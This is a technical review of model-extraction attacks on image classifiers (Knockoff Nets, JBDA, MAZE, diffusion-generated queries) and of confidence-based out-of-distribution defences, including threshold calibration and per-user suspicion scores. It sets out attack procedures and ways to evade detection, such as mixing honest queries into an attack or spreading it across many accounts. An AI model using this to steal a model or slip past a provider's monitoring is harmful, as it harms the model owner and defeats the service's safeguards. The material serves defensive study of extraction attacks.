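# Out-of-distribution defences against model extraction: detecting unrelated queries by model confidence, and the limits of the method

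## How models are copied through queries, and why the queries are often unrelated to the task

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers. The attacker sends many inputs, keeps the answers, and trains a second model on the pairs. Many attackers lack the kind of data the model is meant to handle, so they send it unrelated inputs, such as pictures of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. The model tends to be less confident about such inputs. Out-of-distribution defences use this low confidence to detect them, and the defender can then refuse to answer or give a deliberately poor answer. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, but attackers also target services built on language models.

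### The extraction loop

A company that has trained a valuable model often keeps it on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface (API). The customer sends an image and receives either the most likely class or a probability for each class. The company keeps the model's weights, architecture and training data private. This arrangement is called a prediction service. When an attacker trains a copy of the company's model, the original is called the victim model and the copy is called the clone model.

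*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the attack as a general procedure. The attacker collects some starting inputs, sends them to the victim and stores the answers, then picks a network architecture and trains a first, rough clone on the stored pairs. In many attacks, the attacker then uses the clone to compute new inputs that should reveal more about the victim. The attacker sends these too, adds the new pairs to the training data and retrains the clone, repeating the process until the query budget runs out. In simpler attacks, the attacker sends all the queries in one large batch.

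The most obvious reason to clone a classifier is to save money. Collecting and labelling data is an expensive part of building one, and an attacker can instead get labels from the victim model at API prices. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) spent 30 dollars querying a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, and their copy reached 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's performance. A clone also exposes the victim to further attacks. The attacker can use the clone's internals to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, and these often fool the victim as well. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) also lists privacy attacks, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

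### Why an answer to an irrelevant image is worth having

The face service returned results only for the faces it found in a picture, so Orekondy and colleagues had to send it photographs of faces. An ordinary classifier has no such filter and answers everything, because of the last step in its computation. For each class the network produces a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

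$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier sorts dogs into three breeds, beagle, collie and pug, and a photograph of a beagle gives logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A photograph of a cat might give logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, and probabilities of 0.432, 0.354 and 0.214. These also sum to 1, because the softmax covers only the three breeds and has no "none of these" option. The network's confidence is its largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.936 for the beagle and 0.432 for the cat.

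The second answer is nonsense as a description of the cat, but it is useful because it shows how much the classifier counts the cat's ears and fur towards each breed. A clone that learns to reproduce the whole list of probabilities for tens of thousands of varied pictures combines visual features in much the same way as the victim, including in pictures of dogs. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) traces these attacks to knowledge distillation, the ordinary practice of training a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher". The attacker does the same without the teacher's data.

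Much of the information in a model's answer is in the smaller probabilities. When Orekondy and colleagues reduced a 256-class model's answers to the top class alone, clones were 0.76 to 0.84 times as accurate as those trained on full answers. With the top two classes the figure was 0.91, and with the top five it was 0.96. Returning only labels therefore makes clones less accurate, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found that label-only answers reduced the accuracy of a cloned 200-species bird classifier from 54.8% to 18.0%, while the accuracy of a cloned traffic-sign classifier fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%.

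Unrelated queries work far better when they come from a large, varied collection of photographs than when they are random noise or a narrow set of images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried random noise, and their clones failed to learn from it. A likely reason is that the victim puts most random inputs into a single class and the clone learns to predict that class for every input, as happened in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018). Narrow collections of real images do badly too. Kariyappa and colleagues queried a clothing classifier with handwritten digits and got a clone with 0.41 times the victim's accuracy. Atli and colleagues used retina scans to query four classifiers built for other kinds of images, and the clones scored between 3.9% and 41.9%.

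### Surrogate data: Knockoff Nets

Surrogate data are real images with no deliberate connection to the victim's task, and Knockoff Nets is the standard attack that uses them. Orekondy and colleagues drew 60,000 pictures at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, or from OpenImages, a similar collection. They sent these to four classifiers, for general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. The clones reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the accuracy of their victims. More than 90% of the bird species never appeared among the query images. The clones still recognised these missing species, although the stored image-label pairs for them made no sense to a human reader.

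A refined version of the attack learns which categories of picture to send more often. One of its reward signals favours pictures on which the victim is confident, on the assumption that these resemble the victim's training data. An attacker who uses this signal already tends to avoid low-confidence queries, although the refined attack improved only slightly on random sampling when the pool did not contain the victim's own training images.

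Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 random ImageNet pictures and five victims.

| Victim's task (dataset) | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy | Victim's labels also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 42% |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.1% | 94.8% | none |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | none |
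| Retina images (Diabetic5) | 71.1% | 53.5% | none |

The Caltech result is less surprising because the two collections share many categories. The traffic-sign result is more striking, since the clone came within 3.3 percentage points of its victim's accuracy even though the collections had no labels in common. But all the victims and clones in the table started from networks that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, which helped considerably. When the victim was a small traffic-sign network trained from scratch to 91.5% accuracy, the same attack produced a clone with only 54.5% accuracy.

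### Altered examples: JBDA

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, or JBDA, suits an attacker who has a handful of genuine examples. Papernot and colleagues devised it to attack a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind. They began with 150 genuine digit images and, in a second run, with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. In each round they trained the clone on everything labelled so far, made a slightly altered copy of every image, and asked the victim to label the copies, which doubled the collection. In the form that later papers give, the alteration is

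$$x' = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(C(x), y)\big)$$

where $C$ is the clone, $y$ the victim's label for image $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ the clone's training loss and $\lambda$ a small step size. (The original paper writes the step with the derivative of the class output instead of the loss.) The step moves each pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the clone less sure of the label. The queries thus drift towards the borders between classes, and the victim's answers there show where the borders run.

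After six rounds, the two clones classified 81.2% and 67.0% of test digits correctly, compared with roughly 95% for the victim. The attackers wanted adversarial examples rather than an accurate copy, and the victim misclassified 84.24% of the examples they computed with the better clone.

Juuti and colleagues noticed that repeated steps of this kind can pile up in the same places and stop yielding anything new. Their remedy picks a random class $y_T$ other than the victim's label and steps towards it:

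$$x' = x - \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(C(x), y_T)\big)$$

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) lists this variant as Jacobian-TR, also called JBDA-TR. On traffic signs, with ten genuine images per class and about 110,000 queries in total, it raised the clone's agreement with the victim from 16.9% to 47.6%. Part of that gain came from better training settings, which Juuti and colleagues also changed.

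### Generated inputs: data-free extraction

Some attackers start with no images. In MAZE, a generator network turns random numbers into images, which the attacker sends to the victim model. The clone learns to match the victim's outputs on these images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ. MAZE measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(y_T \| y_C)$, which is zero when the victim's probabilities $y_T$ and the clone's probabilities $y_C$ are equal and grows as they move further apart. Training the generator requires the derivative of the victim's output, which the attacker cannot see, so MAZE estimates it by changing an image slightly, querying the victim again and recording how the output changes.

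Kariyappa and colleagues report clones with 0.91 to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy on four datasets. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the number of queries required in the millions, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) also trains its clone on synthesised images, using a query-generation method meant to reduce the number of queries. *CaBaGe* (2024) reached 75.96% accuracy on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, against a victim with 77.52%. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) generates its queries with Stable Diffusion, an off-the-shelf program that makes pictures from text prompts, and uses up to 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Pictures generated this way may look much more like the victim's own data than MAZE's do.

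The basic versions of all these attacks date from 2016 to 2020, and the models they targeted were small by present standards. Recent papers still use the attacks as test cases. *DeepTracer* (2025) tests its protection against JBDA, Knockoff Nets and data-free extraction, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two extraction attacks.

### The data-limited attacker and the parts of a defence

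An input is in-distribution for a model if it comes from the kind of data the model learned to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The defences rest on the premise that extraction queries are mostly OOD. Kariyappa and Qureshi express this premise as an assumption that the attacker is "data-limited", meaning that the attacker lacks a large number of inputs representative of the victim's training data. To support it, they compared a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on different queries. Held-out test images, which stood in for honest customers' queries, mostly received high confidence values. The queries from Knockoff Nets, which were CIFAR-100 images, and those from JBDA clustered at lower values.

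Their evidence covers two attacks that researchers designed for attackers with little data, so it does not show what queries an attacker with more data would send. Atli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers have so little data, since public datasets and search engines offer images from almost any field. *D-ADD* (2025) still describes attackers as typically having little or no access to the victim's training data.

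A defence built on the assumption needs a score that rates how unusual a query is, a threshold that turns the score into a decision, and a response for the queries it flags. Kariyappa and Qureshi use confidence as the score, flag every query at or below the threshold, and answer flagged queries with deliberately wrong probabilities. With a threshold of 0.7, their defence would return a true answer for the beagle above and a false one for the cat. These parts can be chosen separately. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its score largely on how badly a second network reconstructs the query image, and responds with either a refusal or a computational puzzle that the customer must solve before seeing the prediction.

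Two rates describe how well the score and threshold work. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attack queries that the defender flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest queries that the defender flags. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 attack queries and 50 of 1,000 honest ones, the rates are 90% and 5%. Some papers, including one by Atli and colleagues, give the true-negative rate instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Raising the confidence threshold flags more queries of both kinds, so both rates rise.

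Researchers compare scores without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack query gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. A company still has to pick one threshold. If that threshold gives a false-positive rate of 5%, a service with a million honest queries a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

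## Scoring a query by confidence and setting the threshold

The simplest detector uses a number that the classifier computes anyway. The service turns the logits into probabilities, takes the largest as the confidence, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It flags an input $x$ when

$$\max_i p_i(x) \le \tau$$

A service that already reports probabilities only has to add the comparison with the threshold. The detector needs no second network, and it scores each query separately, so the company does not have to keep a history of each customer's queries.

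### Where the score comes from

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a classifier's confidence, measured by its maximum softmax probability, to detect inputs that it gets wrong and inputs from a different source than its training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the score was still hard to beat five years later. It is harder to beat on small classifiers than on large ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with other pictures of objects as the outliers, confidence had an AUROC of 88.0%, and the best score that left the classifier unchanged had 90.6%. For a 1,000-class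 ImageNet classifier and more obviously different pictures, the figures were 85.2% and 95.7%.

In the original experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A film-review classifier separated film reviews from other kinds of review almost as well (94%). The weakest result, 61%, came from a program that labels parts of speech, which Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on newspaper text and tested against blog posts, which resemble newspaper text.

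The same experiments show why no single threshold suits every classifier. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so a threshold of 70% would let most of the noise through. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored higher than the noise. A 100-class image classifier had an average confidence of only 56% on photographs of scenes, but it also averaged just 66% on the test images it got wrong, so the same threshold would probably flag many honest queries. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a confidence value can mislead on its own and is useful mainly when compared with the same network's confidence on normal inputs.

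Low confidence is also a sign of an ordinary mistake. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated the classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. Among honest users' queries, a detector will therefore disproportionately flag those that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

### Confidence on extraction queries

Kariyappa and Qureshi applied this score to model extraction in their defence, Adaptive Misinformation. Their motivating comparison of honest, Knockoff Nets and JBDA queries is a single graph for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For each group of queries, a curve shows the share with confidence at or below each value. The height of a curve at $\tau$ is therefore the share of that group that the detector would flag, which is the false-positive rate for honest queries and the detection rate for attack queries. The paper gives no figures for the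 gap between the honest curve and the attack curves.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report results for the same type of network and the same pair of datasets, with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers. Scoring by confidence gave an AUROC of 87.2%. The threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also flagged 53% of the honest CIFAR-10 images. Photographs of places and handwritten digits were easier to separate. At the same detection rate, the method flagged 42% of honest images when the outliers were places and 24% when they were digits.

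These networks had ordinary training. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defended classifiers should do better because they used outlier exposure, which trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on a sample of unrelated data. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against similar pictures from 88.0% to 94.8%. Without such training, a company with an AUROC in the high eighties may have to flag about half of its legitimate queries to catch nearly all of the attack queries.

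### Which way to move the threshold

Under the rule in Kariyappa and Qureshi's 2019 preprint, raising the threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more honest ones. The cat photograph, with a confidence of 0.432, would pass a threshold of 0.4 but not one of 0.7. Kariyappa and Qureshi mistakenly write that lowering the threshold catches more attack queries and flags more honest ones, which could mislead anyone who implements the defence. The mistake remains in the version published at the CVPR conference in 2020.

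*ASAT* (2025) uses a rule of the same form and confirms the direction. Kariyappa and Qureshi's sentence would be correct if high scores meant "unusual", as they do in Zhang and colleagues' convention. The slip does not affect the experiments. The formula that mixes true and false answers correctly gives more weight to the false answer when confidence is below the threshold.

### Setting the threshold from honest queries alone

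A company will normally have honest data, such as test images that it kept out of training, but it may have no examples of an attack. It can still set a threshold by deciding what share of honest queries it is willing to flag. *DSDE* (2024) gives the formula. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the confidences of $n$ honest inputs, and let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate that the company will tolerate. Then

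$$\tau = \inf\{s : \hat F(s) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \hat F(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \le s]$$

Here $\hat F(s)$ is the share of honest inputs with confidence at or below $s$, and $\tau$ is the lowest confidence at which this share reaches $\alpha$. With 1,000 honest images and a tolerance of 5%, the company sorts the confidences from lowest to highest and sets $\tau$ to the 50th.

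The true false-positive rate will differ somewhat from 5%, because the 1,000 images are only a sample. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points for the 50th of 1,000 scores and about 2.1 points for the 5th of 100, so a threshold set from a small sample can miss the target badly. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the beta distribution to pick a more cautious threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying at or below 5%, a company with 1,000 images would use roughly the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th, which lowers the detection rate slightly.

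This method controls only the false-positive rate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that in-distribution data are enough to set that rate, but trading it off against missed outliers requires some outliers. A company that sets its threshold this way can't tell from honest data alone whether it is catching 90% of an attack's queries or 10%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi instead require the defender to keep the classifier's accuracy for honest customers above some minimum. Checking this also requires only honest data, but the data need correct labels. The requirement is looser than a cap on the false-positive rate, because a false answer does not reduce accuracy if the classifier's true answer was also wrong. In their experiments, they vary the threshold and plot the resulting trade-off, but they give no procedure for choosing a value.

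Setting the threshold from honest data works only if those data resemble the honest queries the service will receive. A network is usually more confident about images it was trained on, so a threshold set from training images would be too high, and the detector would flag too many new honest queries. Test images are better, but they may be cleaner than customers' photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that a blurry picture of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier that recognises dogs. When they counted corrupted and restyled images as honest inputs, all the methods they tested had considerable difficulty.

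The errors can also be concentrated in certain types of input. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) applies a calibrated threshold to recordings from a space launcher's engine. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the calibration data, mostly from two types of recording. In testing, it flagged 9 of the 60 recordings of one of these types. A classification service could have the same problem if some customers photograph unusual but legitimate subjects.

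Honest traffic also changes over time. According to *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector is unusable in production if its false-positive rate doubles unnoticed. The company can recompute the threshold from recent traffic, but that traffic may include attack queries. A threshold at the 5th percentile of recent confidence scores flags 5% of those queries, however many are attacks. If attack queries make up 20% of the traffic, the detector can catch at most a quarter of them. Recalibration therefore needs queries that the company has good reason to consider honest, such as those from customers it knows.

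Recent detectors for language-model services also take their thresholds from honest queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) divides past honest queries into two pools, one for setting the threshold and one for measuring the false-positive rate, because the queries used to set the threshold will nearly always show the intended rate. The second pool must also be large enough to measure the rate precisely. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) scores queries in batches of 50, sets a 95th-percentile cut-off from 16 honest batches and keeps four for checking. Four batches can only give a false-positive rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is too coarse to confirm a target of 5%.

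### Tuning the threshold on examples of attacks

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks*, assume that the defender also has a few attack queries. Their defence, AMAO, scores queries by temperature-scaled confidence, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. They chose the constant and the threshold that best separated honest queries from attack queries in a small validation set, which included about 100 attack queries. These came from Knockoff Nets, JBDA-TR and CloudLeak, another attack that computes its queries by altering real examples. A company could get similar samples by running published attacks against its own model.

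Tuning in this way gives the defender an estimate of the detection rate, which honest data cannot provide, but the estimate holds only for attacks that resemble the samples. Jiang and colleagues checked this by tuning on one attack and testing on the others, and report that the settings carried over well. This is encouraging, but the detector's designers knew about all three attacks. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work on outlier detection for tuning and testing on the same outliers, which makes results look better than they are. In their benchmark, the outliers used for tuning come from different categories than those used for testing. The equivalent for extraction would be to keep at least one whole attack out of the tuning, preferably one that obtains its queries differently.

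The ratio of attack to honest queries in the validation set also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose one threshold gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and a lower one gives 70% and 1%. On a set with equal numbers of attack and honest queries, the first threshold classifies 90% of queries correctly and the second 84.5%, so the first looks better. But suppose only one query in 100 on the live service belongs to an attack. About 8% of the queries flagged at the first threshold would then be attack queries, compared with about 41% at the second. A defender who tunes for accuracy on a balanced set will therefore tend to choose a threshold that flags far too many honest queries on the live service.

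The company can combine the two methods by using honest queries to find the highest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable, then running the attack samples through the detector to see how many it catches. A poor sample of attacks then makes the estimated detection rate wrong but does not increase the number of honest customers affected.

### From suspicious queries to suspicious users

An honest customer will occasionally send an odd picture, and an attacker's pictures will sometimes receive high confidence. A company can learn more by looking at many queries from the same account. AMAO gives each user a suspicion score, which is the share of the user's queries that the detector has flagged:

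$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Detect}(x_i)$$

$N$ is the number of queries the user has sent, and $\mathrm{Detect}(x_i)$ is 1 if the detector flags query $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues recommend waiting until $N$ is above about 50 before relying on the score. AMAO falsifies answers only for users whose score is too high, so an otherwise normal customer still gets a true answer to an odd query, whereas Adaptive Misinformation would give a false one.

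An attacker who knows about the score can lower it by mixing honest queries with attack queries, but Jiang and colleagues give an example to show that this takes many honest queries. Their detector is 80% accurate, and the company treats a user as malicious if the score exceeds 0.1. If a share $a$ of the user's queries are attack queries and the detector flags 80% of those, the score is $0.8a$. To keep the score at or below 0.1, $a$ can be at most 0.125, so at least 87.5% of the queries must be honest. The attacker therefore sends at least eight queries in total for each attack query (the paper says about ten). An attack that needs 50,000 queries would require 400,000, of which 350,000 are honest. Jiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have so many honest inputs, and an attacker who did have them would hardly need unrelated images.

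The calculation leaves out false positives. If "80% accurate" means that the detector correctly classifies 80% of each kind of query, it also flags 20% of honest queries. Every ordinary customer would then score about 0.2, twice the limit, and the company would treat them all as malicious. An attacker could not get below 0.1 with any mixture of queries either. The figure of 87.5% is correct only for a detector that never flags an honest query.

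With a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the expected score is $ad + (1-a)f$. If the limit for users is $t$, and $t$ lies between $f$ and $d$, the attacker can stay within it as long as

$$a \le \frac{t-f}{d-f}$$

The table applies this to several cases. The last row uses the rates that Wang and Xiao measured for CIFAR-100 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | User limit | Average honest score | Honest share the attacker needs | Total queries per attack query |
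|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 87.5% | 8 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 93.3% | 15 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | impossible | honest users exceed the limit too |
| 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 83.3% | 6 |
| 95% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 47.6% | 1.9 |

The company has to set the user limit comfortably above the false-positive rate. Even the weak detector in the last row can then separate an average honest customer, who scores 0.53, from an attacker who sends only CIFAR-100 images and scores 0.95. But the attacker can avoid detection by sending about as many honest queries as attack queries, which only doubles the number of queries.

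The chance that an honest customer exceeds the limit depends on how many of their queries the company has seen. In the second row, honest customers score 0.05 on average and the limit is 0.10. After exactly 50 queries, an honest customer exceeds the limit if the detector has flagged six or more. If false positives are independent of each other, this happens to about 4% of honest customers. After 500 queries, almost none exceed it. A minimum of 50 queries is therefore rather low for a service with many customers. But a higher minimum makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by opening more accounts. Splitting an attack doesn't change the share of flagged queries in each account, but 50,000 queries spread over 1,000 accounts come to only 50 per account, too few for the company to judge any of them under a higher minimum.

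False positives are probably not independent, because one customer's queries tend to resemble each other. A customer with a poor camera or an unusual subject may have a false-positive rate several times the average, and sending more queries then makes the wrong verdict more certain. If the detector flags 15% of one legitimate type of image, as it did with one type of engine recording, the score of a customer who sends only that type will approach 0.15 and exceed a limit of 0.10.

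A company should measure false positives by customer as well as by query. *Let Them Steal* (2026) does this for a language-model defence that uses its own suspicion score. The tests include 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 queries each and several profiles of heavy users. For a simulated researcher who asks long technical questions, the 95th percentile of the score was 0.53, below the threshold of 0.60, while the attacker's score averaged 0.86.

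## Why highly confident networks make the threshold hard to set

A confidence threshold such as 0.7 is useful only if most honest queries score above it and most unrelated ones score below it. Some networks are overconfident and give almost every input a score above 0.9. This overconfidence can take two forms. The first is compression, where nearly all scores are close to 1 but honest queries still score higher than unrelated ones. Rescaling the scores fixes this. The second is overlap, where many unrelated queries score as high as honest ones, so no threshold separates the two groups. Overlap is harder to fix because the score no longer contains the information needed to tell the groups apart.

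### Compression: the order survives in the third decimal place

Take a classifier with ten classes, and suppose that the nine losing classes all have the same logit. If the winning logit exceeds them by a gap $g$, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-g}}$$

An honest query with a logit gap of 12 gets a confidence of 0.99994, and an unrelated query with a gap of 8 gets 0.99699. The gaps are easy to tell apart, but a confidence threshold that separates the two queries has to lie between 0.99699 and 0.99994. Both queries would pass a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 3, and even one of 0.99, which corresponds to a gap of 6.8.

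Small changes in honest traffic can then move many users across the cut-off. Suppose the gaps of honest queries follow a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, and the company flags every query with a gap below 10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9996. It flags 2.3% of honest queries. If customers' pictures become slightly blurrier and every gap falls by 1, the typical confidence drops from 0.99994 to 0.99985, and the same cut-off flags 16%. The crowding makes this change hard to notice when monitoring average confidence, and it makes a threshold chosen by eye almost worthless. It does not cause the extra flags, since the same customers would cross the equivalent cut-off on the gap.

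Rounding does more damage because it can erase the ranking of queries by confidence. A service that stores confidence to two decimals records 1.00 for both example queries, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidence to exactly 1 whenever the gap is 20 or more.

The remedy is to compute a score from the logits that spreads out high confidence values. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $g - \ln 9$ in this example, or 9.8 and 5.8 for the two queries. The log-odds rank queries in the same order as confidence, so the AUROC stays the same, and a threshold set at the 5th percentile of honest scores flags the same queries on either scale. Raising the softmax temperature also spreads the scores out.

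### Overlap: the order itself is wrong

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence scores were not especially bunched together. Its average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images, which stand in for honest queries here, and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was still only 85.0%, so in about one random pair in seven the house number scored higher than the test image, and rescaling the scores would not change that order.

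A company can therefore use the AUROC to tell quickly which problem it has. A high AUROC with a threshold that is hard to set points to compression, and a low AUROC points to overlap, provided that the test data are sound. In a benchmark described in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the supposed outliers included a class that the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

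The Caltech classifier shares many labels with ImageNet, from which Atli and colleagues drew their attack queries. A confident answer to a picture from a shared class is correct, so a better detector of unrelated images would let it through too. A company that tests its detector on public photographs should check that it hasn't counted such pictures as unrelated, but an attacker has no reason to remove them from the queries.

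### Why training produces large logits

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. In the ten-class example, the loss is about 0.003 at a gap of 8 and 0.00006 at a gap of 12, but it never reaches zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. For instance, doubling every logit doubles every gap without changing any predicted label.

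Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but far more confident than its accuracy justified. The mismatch grew with depth and width. It also grew when they reduced weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, and when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They do not claim that these factors cause the mismatch. A developer who picks the most accurate version of a network will tend to get an overconfident one. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting its probabilities.

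These measurements concern honest images, and large logits alone would only compress the confidence scores. Training contributes to the overlap between honest and unrelated images because the loss has no term for unrelated images, so nothing reduces the gaps between their logits. Correcting a network's general level of confidence does not solve this problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports a general tendency towards overconfidence on out-of-distribution data, though some networks are underconfident. Even after a correction for each network's overall bias, confidence became less reliable for every network as the images moved further from the training data.

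### Why confidence tends to 1 far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence far from the training data is unavoidable in ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit passes on a positive signal unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The argument has four steps.

1. As long as no unit switches between passing and blocking its signal, the network's logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
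2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. As there are finitely many, it eventually enters a region and stays there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The class $k^*$ with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ wins once $\alpha$ is large enough, and its gap over any other class $l$ is
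$$\alpha\,\langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l$$
which grows without limit.
4. The confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of $e^{-\text{gap}}$ over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose the gap grows by 0.8 for each unit of $\alpha$ and the constants are negligible. The gap is then 8 at $\alpha = 10$ and 12 at $\alpha = 15$, as in the compression example. An input can produce these gaps without resembling any class.

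The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, because the gap between the scores of two winning classes with the same row would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except where there is an exact tie for the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. The theorem also requires inputs without an upper limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

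Classifiers can be highly confident on random noise even when its pixels are within the valid range. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, each of the four ordinary classifiers they tested still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of the images.

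This has little relevance to Knockoff Nets, whose queries are ordinary, unscaled photographs. It is more relevant to data-free attacks, in which a generator can produce almost any pattern of pixels, so the attacker would not need realistic pictures to get confident answers.

### Shared features and altered images

For photographs, a more likely cause of overlap is features shared with one of the victim's classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. A network that has learned to tell trucks from frogs and aeroplanes may rely on wheels and a boxy shape, which pickups also have.

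*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) turns this into a general objection. A detector built on a classifier tests whether the prediction is unconfident or the internal features are unusual, but the defender wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. If the classifier's features do not distinguish unrelated images from honest ones, no score computed from those features can distinguish them either. The argument is sound for a classifier trained only on honest data, but it does not establish how often the features fail in this way. Researchers report AUROCs in the high eighties and above for small classifiers, which suggests that the features often do distinguish the two.

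Altered images are a separate problem. Hein and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 test images in repeated small steps along the classifier's gradients, and its average confidence rose to 1.000, compared with 0.949 for unaltered images. The AUROC was 3.4%, so a detector based on confidence would nearly always rate an altered image as more likely to be an honest query than an unaltered one.

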